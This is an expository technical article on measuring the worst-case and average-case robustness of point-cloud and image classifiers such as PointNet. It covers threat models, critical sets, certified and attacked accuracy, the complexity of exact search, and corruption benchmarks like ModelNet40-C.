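# Worst-case and average-case robustness evaluation of point-cloud and image classifiers

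## Average-case and worst-case accuracy defined

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, for example "chair" for a 3D scan of a chair, and its accuracy is the share of test inputs it labels correctly. Robustness evaluation measures how much of that accuracy remains after small changes to the inputs, and the result depends on how the evaluator chooses the changes. In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019) tested PointNet, a neural network that classifies objects from sets of 3D points, on ModelNet40, a standard dataset with 40 object categories. Its accuracy on a sample of 200 objects was 82.5%. Accuracy fell to 79.4% when they removed a random quarter of each object's points, and to 17.9% when they used a search to choose which points to remove, up to a quarter of them.

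Of the objects that the network first classified correctly, about 96% were still classified correctly after the random removal, and about 22% after the search. The sampling error for 200 objects is a few percentage points, which is small compared with the gap of more than 60. The results differ because the two tests measure different things. *Average-case accuracy* is the expected share of correct answers when the change is drawn at random from a stated distribution. *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of inputs that stay correctly classified under every change the rules allow.

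### Point clouds, voxel grids and pixels

A *point cloud* is an unordered set of 3D points that samples the surface of an object or scene. Laser scanners produce such sets directly. Each point may also have extra values such as colour. The order of the points carries no information, so a classifier should give the same label for all $n!$ orderings of $n$ points.

PointNet gets this property from a simple construction. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, passed every point separately through the same small network $h$, which turns its coordinates into a long list of features (1,024 of them in the standard version). For each feature the network keeps only the largest value that any point attains, a step known as max pooling. Further layers $\gamma$ turn these maxima into a score for each label:

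$$f(x) = \gamma\left(\max_{p \in x} h(p)\right)$$

The full version adds two small networks that align the cloud and its features, but the maximum is what matters for robustness. It does not depend on the order of the points, or on any point that supplies no feature's largest value. The *critical set* of a cloud consists of the points whose individual removal changes the pooled features.

Older 3D networks work on a *voxel grid*, which divides space into small cubes and records which ones the object fills. *3D ShapeNets* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2014) used a 30×30×30 grid, with 1 for a cell inside the object and 0 for an empty one. VoxNet (2015) applies 3D filters to a 32×32×32 grid, and its final layers output a label. Converting points to a grid merges all points that fall into the same cell, so deleting one of several points in a cell changes nothing. A limit of 50 voxels is therefore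 different from a limit of 50 points.

An image is a flat grid of *pixels*, each usually with three colour values. Pixels cannot be taken out of the grid, so "removing" one means overwriting it with a neutral value such as black or grey, which makes removal a kind of modification.

Four datasets come up again and again in this field:

- **ModelNet40** holds 12,311 computer-drawn models of objects in 40 categories, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each model, and many later studies do the same. The objects are complete and free of sensor noise.
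- **KITTI** holds laser scans and other recordings from a car in traffic. Wicker and Kwiatkowska cut 5,000 single-object clouds out of the scans and labelled them car, truck or other.
- **CIFAR-10** holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes, 10,000 of them for testing.
- **ImageNet**, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes and more than a million training photographs, which most networks read at about 224×224 pixels.

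A count of changed pixels or points means little without the size of the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and a standard ModelNet40 cloud has 1,024 points, while an ImageNet input has about 50,000 pixels. Changing ten pixels therefore alters about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image but 0.02% of an ImageNet input.

### Which changes the rules allow

A *threat model* defines which edits an attacker may make to an input, how many, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. A *white-box* search can use the classifier's weights and its gradients, which describe how the output changes with each input value. A *black-box* search can use only the outputs.

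For point clouds there are three basic edits. Removal deletes points, addition inserts new ones, and modification moves existing ones. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, put all three on one scale by counting the edits needed to turn a cloud $x$ into a cloud $x'$:

$$d(x, x') = \max(|x|, |x'|) - |x \cap x'|$$

Here $|x|$ is the number of points in $x$, and $x \cap x'$ is the set of points in both clouds. Removing, adding, or moving three points gives a distance of 3. Removing two points and adding one gives 2, because one removal and the addition together count as a single move. The *budget* $k$ is the largest distance that the threat model permits.

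Even at the same $k$, the result depends on which edits are allowed. A threat model that allows any mixture of the three edits includes every change that a removal-only model allows, so worst-case accuracy under the mixture can only be equal or lower. For PointNet, moving a point exactly onto another point has the same effect as deleting it, because a duplicate cannot raise any maximum. An attacker who may move $k$ points can therefore do everything that an attacker who may remove $k$ points can, provided at least one point stays untouched.

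All of these budgets limit the number of edits but not the size of each one. They are called $\ell_0$ budgets, after the $\ell_0$ "norm", which counts the non-zero entries of a list. It isn't a true norm, because doubling every entry should double a norm but leaves this count unchanged. For clouds and images, the count usually runs over whole points or pixels, so a moved point counts as 1 even if all three of its coordinates change.

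Other budgets limit the size of the change. An $\ell_\infty$ budget caps the largest single displacement, and an $\ell_2$ budget caps the Euclidean length of all displacements combined. An $\ell_0$ budget of 1 lets one point move any distance, while an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01 lets all 1,024 points move by at most 0.01 each. A classifier can do well under one of these two budgets and badly under the other, and no general formula converts one score into the other.

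Naderi and Bajić (2023) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* that all of these norms compare two clouds point by point, so both clouds must have the same number of points. For point removal and addition, researchers who want a geometric measure instead use distances between nearest neighbours in the two clouds. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances, and the Chamfer distance is their sum.

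Wicker and Kwiatkowska argue that counting changed points or cells suits 3D data better. A small change to every cell of a voxel grid would put a faint trace of an object throughout the scene's empty space, which does not occur in real scenes. Moving every point by more than a negligible amount can destroy the shape that people recognise. Their argument is convincing for missing data, where a point is either present or absent, but weaker for sensor noise, which moves every point a little.

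### The formulas

Let $f$ be the classifier and $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$ the test inputs with their true labels. Let $A_k(x)$ be the set of all versions of $x$ that the threat model allows within budget $k$, including $x$ itself. For the average case the evaluator also has to choose a probability distribution $D_k(x)$ over these versions, for instance "remove exactly $k$ points, with every choice of $k$ points equally likely". The probability that input $i$ keeps its correct label is then

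$$p_i(k) = \Pr_{x' \sim D_k(x_i)}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

and average-case accuracy is the mean of these probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Avg}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(k)$$

Some evaluations keep the $p_i(k)$ separate. Each one is called the *probabilistic robustness* of its input, and the evaluation reports how many inputs have a value that reaches a required threshold, such as 0.99.

Worst-case accuracy replaces the probability with a minimum:

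$$\mathrm{Worst}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{x' \in A_k(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A single damaging version among billions changes an input's contribution to $\mathrm{Worst}(k)$ from 1 to 0. A minimum never exceeds an average over the same set, so $\mathrm{Worst}(k) \le \mathrm{Avg}(k)$ for every distribution that stays within the budget.

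A third quantity belongs to each input separately. The *minimal change* is the smallest number of edits that makes the classifier err:

$$m_i = \min\{\, d(x_i, x') : f(x') \ne y_i \,\}$$

The minimum is over all versions that the edit rules permit, regardless of the number of edits. It is 0 if the classifier already gets the input wrong, and infinite if no permitted edit causes an error. For removals, Wicker and Kwiatkowska instead use the smallest removal that changes the network's original prediction. The two definitions agree for inputs that the network initially labels correctly.

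Minimal changes give the whole worst-case curve at once. An input survives every change of up to $k$ edits exactly when its minimal change is larger than $k$, so

$$\mathrm{Worst}(k) = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } m_i > k}{N}$$

At $k = 0$ the worst-case curve equals ordinary accuracy. At each later $k$ it drops by the share of inputs whose minimal change is exactly $k$, so it never rises. The average-case curve can rise, because removing one more point sometimes deletes a misleading one and corrects an error.

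### Three inputs of five points

In this example, the classifier correctly labels three intact clouds, A, B and C, with five points each. The budget is $k = 1$, and the only allowed edit is removing a point.

| Input | Single removals that cause an error | Probability of a correct label | Correct under every removal | Minimal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 5 | 1.0 | yes | more than 1 |
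| B | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | no | 1 |
| C | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | no | 1 |

If the test removes one point at random, average-case accuracy is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or 86.7%. Only A is classified correctly after every possible removal, so worst-case accuracy is 1/3, or 33.3%. If the minimal change for A is 3, the worst-case curve is 100% at $k = 0$, 33.3% at $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, and 0% at $k = 3$.

The average depends on details of the distribution that are easy to leave out of a report. If the distribution also includes the option of removing nothing, with all six options equally likely, the average rises from 86.7% to 88.9%. Worst-case accuracy does not depend on the distribution, so it stays at 33.3%. A short random test can also miss the weakness. A tester who tries one random removal per cloud has a 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, chance of seeing no errors and reporting 100% accuracy.

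### Bounds from attacks and from proofs

An evaluator can test every possible removal from a five-point cloud, but real inputs have too many possible changes to test them all. The ModelNet clouds in Wicker and Kwiatkowska's study held 2,048 points, and there are more than $10^{498}$ ways to remove 512 of them. Random sampling still estimates average-case accuracy well, because its error depends on the number of samples, not the number of possible changes. For worst-case accuracy, evaluators can normally find only upper and lower bounds.

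The upper bound on worst-case accuracy is *attacked accuracy*, the share of inputs still classified correctly after a particular search for damaging changes. Every input that the search breaks is truly breakable, because the search produces a damaging version that anyone can check. An input that the search fails to break may be safe, or the search may have been too weak. In the toy example, a search that finds the damaging removal for B but misses the one for C gives an attacked accuracy of 66.7%, twice the true worst case. *Gradient masking*, a state in which the classifier's gradients mislead a search, can greatly increase this error.

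The lower bound comes from proofs. *Certified accuracy* is the share of inputs for which a mathematical argument, a certificate, establishes that no allowed change alters the correct label. A certified input is truly safe, while an input without a certificate may be safe as well. A method that proves A safe reaches 33.3% in the toy example, and a cruder one that proves nothing reports 0%. Together:

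$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{worst-case accuracy} \le \text{attacked accuracy}$$

This ordering holds only when the proofs are correct and all three figures refer to the same classifier, test inputs and threat model. Some certification methods rely on random sampling, and Zhang and colleagues stress that such a method has a small probability, for example 0.001, of producing a false guarantee. With these methods, the left-hand inequality holds only with high probability.

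Average-case accuracy is higher than worst-case accuracy, but it can be higher or lower than attacked accuracy. In the toy example, if the attack search finds no errors, attacked accuracy is 100%, compared with an average-case accuracy of 86.7%.

PointNet's 17.9% is an attacked accuracy because the search was limited to five seconds per object. The true worst-case accuracy on the sampled objects, with a quarter of the points removed, is between 0% and 17.9%. The random test removed points in one random order per object and counted the object as misclassified from its first error onwards, even if a later removal would have restored the correct label. On average this rule can only lower the score, so 79.4% is, sampling error aside, a slightly pessimistic estimate of average-case accuracy for the same number of removed points. It is also a very loose upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

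### Chance accuracy and zero accuracy

A classifier that guesses uniformly among 40 labels is right 2.5% of the time, which is often roughly the lowest accuracy that random damage causes. Worst-case accuracy can fall to 0%, because an *untargeted* search can try many allowed changes to each input and succeeds if any one of them produces a wrong label. If each of the three toy clouds had one damaging removal, worst-case accuracy would be 0% while average-case accuracy was still 80%, so a worst-case accuracy of 0% does not mean that the classifier's answers have become random.

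A *targeted* search is harder because it must produce one particular wrong label. Its failure is weaker evidence that an input is safe, since an input that the search fails to get classified as "sofa" may still be misclassified as "table". The share of inputs that survive a targeted search for one label is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but usually a looser one than an untargeted search gives.

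A classifier that labels every input "chair" provides a baseline for worst-case accuracy. No change to the input can alter its output, so its worst-case accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy at every perturbation budget. With 40 balanced classes, both are 2.5%. A network whose accuracy under attack is below 2.5% has lower worst-case accuracy than this classifier, which ignores its input.

The chance level depends on the test sample as well as the number of labels. Uniform guessing among 40 labels scores 2.5% on average, whatever the class sizes, but always naming the largest class scores that class's share of the test set. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) calls ModelNet40 "very imbalanced" and uses 25 test objects from each of its ten largest classes. On that sample, always naming one of those ten classes scores 10%, even though the network's output can still be any of 40 labels.

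Averaging accuracy within each class and then across classes brings the score of a classifier that always gives the same answer back to 2.5%. For PointNet, Qi and colleagues report 89.2% accuracy over all test objects and 86.2% averaged across classes.

Accuracy can fall below chance even in a random test. On the three-class KITTI task, VoxNet scored 6.5% after 95% of the input was removed at random, while uniform guessing would score 33%. The first-error rule may explain part of this, since each object had many opportunities to fail and could not recover from an error. The network may also have given nearly empty grids the same label, one that few of the objects had.

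## Theory: why random changes miss the damaging ones

Suppose a classifier errs on a cloud of 1,024 points whenever five particular points are missing, and that no other loss harms it. An attacker who knows the five needs a budget of 5. A random removal of 50 points, ten times as many, causes the error only if it includes all five. There are $\binom{1024}{50}$ equally likely removals of 50 points. The damaging ones consist of the five points plus any 45 of the other 1,019, so the probability of an error is

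$$\frac{\binom{1019}{45}}{\binom{1024}{50}} = \frac{50\cdot 49\cdot 48\cdot 47\cdot 46}{1024\cdot 1023\cdot 1022\cdot 1021\cdot 1020} \approx 2.3\times 10^{-7}$$

or about 2.3 in 10 million. This is the hypergeometric formula, which covers draws without replacement. The right-hand fraction follows the five points one at a time: the first is among the 50 removed with probability 50/1024, the second, given the first, with probability 49/1023, and so on. A tester who tried a million random removals on this cloud would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing any error at all.

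The probability that a random removal finds a weakness depends heavily on how many points must be removed together. Removing 50 points at random includes a given point 4.9% of the time, so random trials soon find a weakness that depends on a single point. If the weakness depends on a group of five, even removing half the cloud at random takes out all five only 3.1% of the time.

A real classifier may have many damaging sets of points. If removing any one of $M$ different five-point sets causes an error, and removing further points never repairs it, a random removal of 50 points contains $M \times 2.3\times10^{-7}$ of these sets on average. With a thousand such sets, the probability of an error is at most 0.02%. With a million scattered at random over the cloud, it is about 20%, and with five million, about 68%. Even five million is only one in 1.9 million of the 9.3 trillion five-point sets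 in a cloud of 1,024 points.

Overlap between the damaging sets lowers these figures. For example, the damaging sets could be the 520,710 five-point sets that contain three particular points. Removing 50 points at random would then cause an error only if all three were among them, which happens 0.011% of the time. If the same number of damaging sets were scattered at random, an error would occur about 11% of the time. A random test can therefore miss a very large number of damaging sets if they all share the same few points.

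### The critical set of a PointNet

PointNet's structure determines which points can matter. Let $K$ be the number of pooled features. Qi and colleagues prove that every cloud $S$ has a subset $C$ of at most $K$ points, and a larger set of positions $N$, such that the network gives the same output for every cloud that contains $C$ and lies within $N$. The proof takes four steps:

1. The pooled value of feature $j$ is $u_j = \max_{p \in S} h_j(p)$. The cloud is finite, so at least one point attains this maximum. Pick one such point for each feature.
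2. Let $C$ be the set of picked points. There are $K$ picks, and the same point can be picked for several features, so $C$ has at most $K$ points.
3. Delete any points outside $C$. No feature can rise, because deletion adds no new values. No feature can fall, because its picked point is still there. The later layers receive the same $K$ numbers and produce the same output.
4. Let $N$ contain every position $p$ with $h_j(p) \le u_j$ for all $j$. Adding points at such positions raises no maximum.

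If no two points tie for a maximum, $C$ is the critical set defined earlier. If two points tie, deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both may.

The standard PointNet has $K$ = 1,024 pooled features and takes 1,024 points as input, so a bound of $K$ points allows every point in the cloud. The theorem also assumes that $h$ processes each point separately. The full network violates this assumption because its two alignment sub-networks each pool over the whole cloud to compute a matrix, which they then apply to every point. The argument holds again if we also keep the points that attain the maxima in both sub-networks, but the bound then grows to 3 × 1,024 points.

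Wicker and Kwiatkowska computed critical sets for 1,000 ModelNet test objects of 2,048 points each. The sets typically held 450 to 500 points, a little under a quarter of the cloud, so deleting one point at random has about a three-in-four chance of leaving every pooled feature unchanged.

This favours survival under random loss, but it cannot be the whole explanation. With 475 critical points out of 2,048, removing ten points at random misses all the critical ones only 7% of the time. Yet when Qi and colleagues randomly removed half of the input points for a version of PointNet without alignment, accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points, even though roughly half of the critical points must have gone too. The rest of the explanation is redundancy. Because $h$ is continuous, a neighbour on the same surface has nearly the same features as the lost point. Random removal rarely takes a whole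 neighbourhood at once, so the maximum usually drops only slightly.

An attacker can use the same theorem to narrow the search for damaging removals. Without ties, every such removal must include at least one critical point, so the search can ignore about three quarters of the cloud at its first step. Wicker and Kwiatkowska make this argument against reading the critical set as a source of robustness, and they build their occlusion search on it. The critical set is a source of robustness when points are removed at random, but it also helps an attacker choose which points to remove.

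### Why accuracy does not collapse at once

After a critical point goes, the runner-up for each of its features takes over. Here is a cloud of four points with three features:

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| d | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The pooled features are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, from a, b and c, so d is not critical and deleting it alone has no effect. Deleting a alone lowers feature 1 only to 0.8, because d then supplies the maximum and becomes critical. Deleting both a and d lowers it to 0.3. If the later layers classify the cloud correctly only when feature 1 exceeds 0.5, deleting both points is damaging even though deleting either one alone is not.

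A search restricted to the original critical set would miss this pair, but one that recomputes the critical set after every deletion can find it. The points of a smallest damaging removal can always be deleted one at a time so that each is critical when it is deleted. If at some step none of the points still to be deleted were critical, deleting them all would change nothing (again assuming no ties), so the points already deleted would do the same damage and the removal would not be the smallest. Finding the smallest removal may still require trying a great many deletion orders.

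Wicker and Kwiatkowska use replacement to explain why PointNet's accuracy did not fall straight to zero. Their search could remove more points than a typical object's original critical set contained, yet some objects were still classified correctly. Replacement is probably part of the reason, and the search's time limit may be another.

The critical set also does not rank its points by importance. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, removed 200 of the 1,024 points in each ModelNet40 cloud. PointNet's accuracy was 87.7% after random removal, 58.1% when they repeatedly removed the points that determined the most pooled features (the most damaging of their several strategies based on the critical set), and 44.3% when they instead ranked points by the gradient of the classification loss. They also point out that the theory covers only networks in which a single point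 determines each pooled feature. Many later point-cloud networks combine neighbouring points before pooling, so the proof above does not apply to them as it stands.

### Random directions in image space

For images, most of the theory concerns small changes to all pixels at once, measured by Euclidean length. An image with $d$ colour values is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a decision boundary separates regions with different labels. Let $\rho$ be the distance from the image to the nearest boundary, which is the length of the smallest worst-case change.

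If the boundary is flat, the shortest path to it is perpendicular and has length $\rho$. A random direction is almost parallel to the boundary. The squares of the $d$ components of a unit vector add up to 1, so its component towards the boundary typically has size about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A step of length $t$ in a random direction therefore moves only about $t/\sqrt{d}$ towards or away from the boundary, and must be about $\sqrt{d}\,\rho$ long to reach it. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 colour values, and about 390 for an ImageNet input of 224×224 pixels.

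Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turned this into a theorem that also covers the cases in between. They let an attacker search for the shortest damaging change within a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions. With $m = 1$ the direction is random and only the length (and sign) is free. With $m = d$ the attacker is unrestricted. For linear classifiers with $L$ classes, the shortest damaging change in the subspace, $\rho_m$, satisfies

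$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\rho \;\le\; \rho_m \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\rho$$

with probability above $1 - 2(L+1)\delta$. The factors $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on $m$ and on the chosen $\delta$, but not on $d$. At $\delta = 0.05$ both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once $m$ reaches 250. A little freedom helps an attacker a lot: with $m$ at 1% of $d$, the required change is only about ten times the worst-case minimum. For a single random direction the constants are loose. With two classes and $\delta = 0.05$, the formulas put the required length anywhere between 0.31 and 33 times $\sqrt{d}\,\rho$, because a random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary.

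Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the general theorem adds a condition. At every point on the boundary between two classes, a ball of radius at least $5\,\zeta_2\,(d/m)\,\rho$ must fit on each side, touching the boundary at that point. Since $\zeta_2$ exceeds 1, a single random direction ($m = 1$) on an ImageNet input requires a radius more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they estimated it from two-dimensional slices. They found the condition plausible for $m$ around $d/1000$, but this evidence is far from enough to support it for $m = 1$.

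Their experiments support the scaling more strongly than the curvature estimates do. They compared $\rho_m$ with $\sqrt{d/m}\,\rho$ on four networks trained on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images each. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 for every $m$ from $d/4$ down to $d/100$. Both $\rho_m$ and $\rho$ come from an approximate search, so either could be larger than the true minimum.

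### From errors in noise to nearby errors

The same geometry works in reverse: an error rate under random noise implies something about the nearest error. *Gaussian noise* adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. For a flat boundary only the component towards it matters, and that component is itself normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise causes an error when this component exceeds $\rho$. If $\mu$ is the error rate and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, then $\mu = \Phi(-\rho/\sigma)$, so

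$$\rho = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through a case with $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%. By the formula, the nearest error is then 0.23 away. In a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical length of $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.54, about 24 times that distance. At one error in a million noisy images, a rate that an ordinary random test would almost certainly not detect, the nearest error is still only 0.48 away.

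Ford and colleagues then tested this on real CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used a gradient-based search to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the flat-boundary prediction. A CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images departed from it most, with errors farther away than predicted. For individual images, errors can also be closer than predicted. For one photograph of a panda, the rate at which noise produced the label "miniature poodle" predicted an error at distance 0.246. A search for that label found one at 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024.

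Part of their argument holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if noise lands in an error region with probability $\mu$ below one half, the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The median distance equals this bound when the boundary is flat.

The inequality concerns the distance to an error from noisy images, not from the clean image. Suppose a classifier errs on every image more than 5.71 away from a clean CIFAR-10 image and on none closer. At $\sigma = 0.1$ its error rate in noise is about 1%, and most noisy images are within 0.2 of an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean image is 5.71 away from one. Inferring errors near the clean image from errors in noise therefore depends on the boundary being roughly flat, which is an empirical finding about particular networks. Ford and colleagues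 report an exception, an MNIST network whose training had made it more resistant to small worst-case changes without improving its accuracy in noise.

### What carries over to counted edits

The factor $\sqrt{d}$ does not apply when the budget limits the number of pixels changed. Consider a linear classifier in which setting any pixel to one extreme raises the score by $c$ and setting it to the other lowers it by $c$. An attacker who changes $k$ pixels can shift the score by $kc$. Setting $k$ random pixels to random extremes typically shifts it by about $\sqrt{k}\,c$, because the changes partly cancel. The attacker's shift is therefore larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$, or about 3 for ten pixels, regardless of image size. The gap is much wider if a few pixels have most of the weight, because the attacker picks those pixels and a random choice mostly misses them, as in the five-point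 example.

The geometric argument is even harder to apply to point removal, because a point is either present or absent. There is no short step in a random direction, and the flatness of the decision boundary has no direct counterpart.

The isoperimetric argument does have a counted version. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove it for inputs made of $n$ independently drawn parts, with distance measured as the number of parts that differ. If a classifier errs on a fixed share of such inputs, then almost every input is within a number of changes proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ of an error. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) adds that, in this setting, an attacker can also find such changes in polynomial time. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on independent variables, supplies a concrete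 constant. If the error rate is $\mu$, then

$$\text{average number of changes to the nearest error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\mu}}$$

At a 1% error rate, the bound is 49 changes for an input with 1,024 parts, or about 4.8% of them. For an ImageNet input with 50,176 pixels, it is 340 changes, or only about 0.7% of the pixels.

Pixels in natural photographs are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real images are concentrated in this way. Artificial noise can meet the independence assumption exactly, for example when a separate coin flip decides whether each of 1,024 points stays in a cloud. If the classifier errs on 1% of these thinned clouds, a thinned cloud is on average at most 49 edits from an error, where an edit deletes a remaining point or restores a deleted one. As with Gaussian noise, the guarantee applies to the noisy input, not the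 intact one. It is also far too loose to show whether deleting five particular points would cause an error.

### The cost of exact search

The certain way to find a minimal change is to test every set of one point, then every set of two, and so on until one causes an error. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ sets of size $k$. Qi and colleagues report that PointNet classified about 1,000 objects per second on a graphics card of the time, which gives these figures for one cloud of 1,024 points:

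| Points removed | Sets to test | Time at 1,000 clouds per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 2 | 523,776 | 9 minutes |
| 3 | 178 million | 2 days |
| 4 | 46 billion | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 9.3 trillion | 290 years |
| 10 | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 10 trillion years |

With hardware a thousand times faster, an exhaustive search over sets of five points would still take about three and a half months, and a search over sets of ten would remain infeasible. Searching over pixel changes requires even more computation because each pixel has about 16.8 million possible colours. Testing every single-pixel change to a CIFAR-10 image takes 17 billion evaluations.

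A cleverer algorithm might avoid most of these tests, but probably not for every network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies networks with yes-or-no inputs. It proves that deciding whether flipping at most $k$ inputs can change the output is *NP-complete* for ordinary networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and a weighted sum. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also provide one for thousands of other problems for which none is known. The proof starts from the vertex-cover problem, which is to decide whether some $k$ nodes of a graph touch every edge. The idea is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a network has one input per node and outputs 1 only when every edge has at least one end switched on. Starting from all zeros, flipping $k$ inputs changes the output exactly when those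 nodes touch every edge.

The same question is easy for linear classifiers because the effects of the flips add up, so sorting the inputs by effect and flipping the top $k$ is enough. Barceló and colleagues also give a fast method for a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees. The difficulty comes from interactions between inputs, like the one between points a and d above.

Their theorem covers flipped inputs, but a similar construction works for removing points from a PointNet-type classifier. Given a graph, the construction creates one point per node and one max-pooled feature per edge. Each feature has value 1 at the edge's two end points and 0 at all other points, so it drops to zero only when both end points are removed. Suppose the later layers err when at least $k(k-1)/2$ features are zero. Removing $k$ points causes an error only if every two of them share an edge,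 so finding such a removal means finding $k$ mutually connected nodes, which is the NP-complete clique problem. Researchers also believe that any algorithm for finding cliques has a running time whose exponent grows with $k$, so a small removal budget does not make the general problem easy.

These results make it unlikely that any fast method is guaranteed to find the minimal change for every network. But they concern the hardest possible networks. A particular trained network may be much easier to analyse, and a search may well find its minimal changes quickly.

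Exact averages are hard to compute as well. Barceló and colleagues show that counting how many settings of the free inputs produce a given output is intractable even for linear classifiers. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) consider the problem of finding the smallest set of inputs that fixes the decision with a given probability when the rest are random. They prove that even approximating the size of this set reasonably well is infeasible unless P = NP. But an evaluator rarely needs an exact average, because random sampling gives a good estimate. With ten thousand random removals, the standard error for one point cloud or image is at most half a percentage point.

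## Random-change tests and benchmarks

PointNet lost only 3.8 percentage points of accuracy when Qi and colleagues deleted half of each object's points at random. The loss was 2.4 percentage points when the original 1,024 points came from furthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from all those already chosen. This method spaces the points evenly, so random deletion leaves fewer large gaps.

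A supplementary experiment in the PointNet paper compared PointNet with VoxNet. Losing half the input points cut VoxNet's accuracy from 86.3% to 46.0%, while PointNet's fell by 3.7 percentage points. The paper concluded that PointNet is "very robust to missing data" and attributed this to the critical set.

These numbers support only the narrower claim that PointNet keeps its average-case accuracy when every point is equally likely to be removed. That is consistent with its much lower accuracy under Wicker and Kwiatkowska's search. The VoxNet comparison is also weak evidence for the critical-set explanation. VoxNet's first layer adds up weighted values from neighbouring cells, so emptying half of the occupied cells can halve its signal. PointNet's maxima barely change because neighbouring points are largely redundant.

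Qi and colleagues also added outlier points. Accuracy stayed above 80% when 20% of the points were outliers, but only for networks trained on data with outliers.

### Corruption suites for point clouds

Random deletion is one kind of damage among many. Taghanaki, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *RobustPointSet*, made six altered copies of ModelNet40, with 2,048 points per object:

- **Noise:** every point moves by a normally distributed amount.
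- **Missing part:** the object falls into eight box-shaped chunks, and one random chunk disappears.
- **Sparse:** only 128 points keep their positions, and the other 1,920 become zeros.
- **Occlusion:** a wall or a piece of another object appears next to the object. Despite the name, this adds points.
- **Rotation:** the object turns by a random angle about a random axis.
- **Translation:** the object shifts by a distance of 0.1.

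Ten classifiers were trained on the unaltered objects, without the random rotations and jitter usually added during training. PointNet scored 89.1% on intact objects, 81.5% on objects with a missing part, 60.5% on the sparse set and 8.8% after rotation. DGCNN, a network that combines each point with its nearest neighbours, scored 92.5% on intact objects, 85.4% on objects with a missing part, 9.3% on the sparse set and 13.4% after rotation.

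Part of the 51-point gap in the sparse result may come from how the test removes points. It sets them to zero, which moves them to the origin rather than deleting them. If the models read these zeros as points, PointNet in effect receives the 128 real points and one extra point at the origin, because it takes a maximum over points, which duplicates don't change. DGCNN would receive 1,920 identical points that crowd into its neighbourhoods.

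In a second experiment, Taghanaki and colleagues trained each network on all versions of the data except one and tested it on the version left out. This changed the networks' average scores by −4.3 to +12.0 points. Training on some kinds of damage helped only a little, and inconsistently, with a new kind.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a larger suite, ModelNet40-C, in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions*. It has 15 corruptions in three groups of five. The density group contains occlusion, a simulated laser scan, local increases in density, local decreases in density, and "cutout", which deletes random clusters of neighbouring points. The noise group contains three kinds of jitter, new points near the surface, and random background points. The transformation group contains rotations of up to 15 degrees, shearing, and three smooth deformations.

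Each corruption has five severity levels, except for occlusion and the laser scan, which use five viewing angles because their severity is hard to rank. The 15 corruptions therefore give 75 altered copies of each of the 2,468 test objects, or 185,100 clouds in total. Across six architectures, the error rate on these clouds was nearly three times as high as on intact objects. Occlusion, rotation and background points were the hardest for most networks.

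The third suite uses fewer and simpler changes. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (Ren, Pan and Liu, 2022) breaks real-world damage into seven "atomic" corruptions: scaling, rotation, jitter, random loss, local loss, randomly added points and added clusters. The suite, ModelNet-C, later became part of the larger PointCloud-C. Across the five severity levels, random loss grows from 25% to 75% of the 1,024 points, and local loss from 100 to 500 points. Of 16 earlier robustness analyses compared in the paper, 14 deleted points at random, but only one deleted whole clusters.

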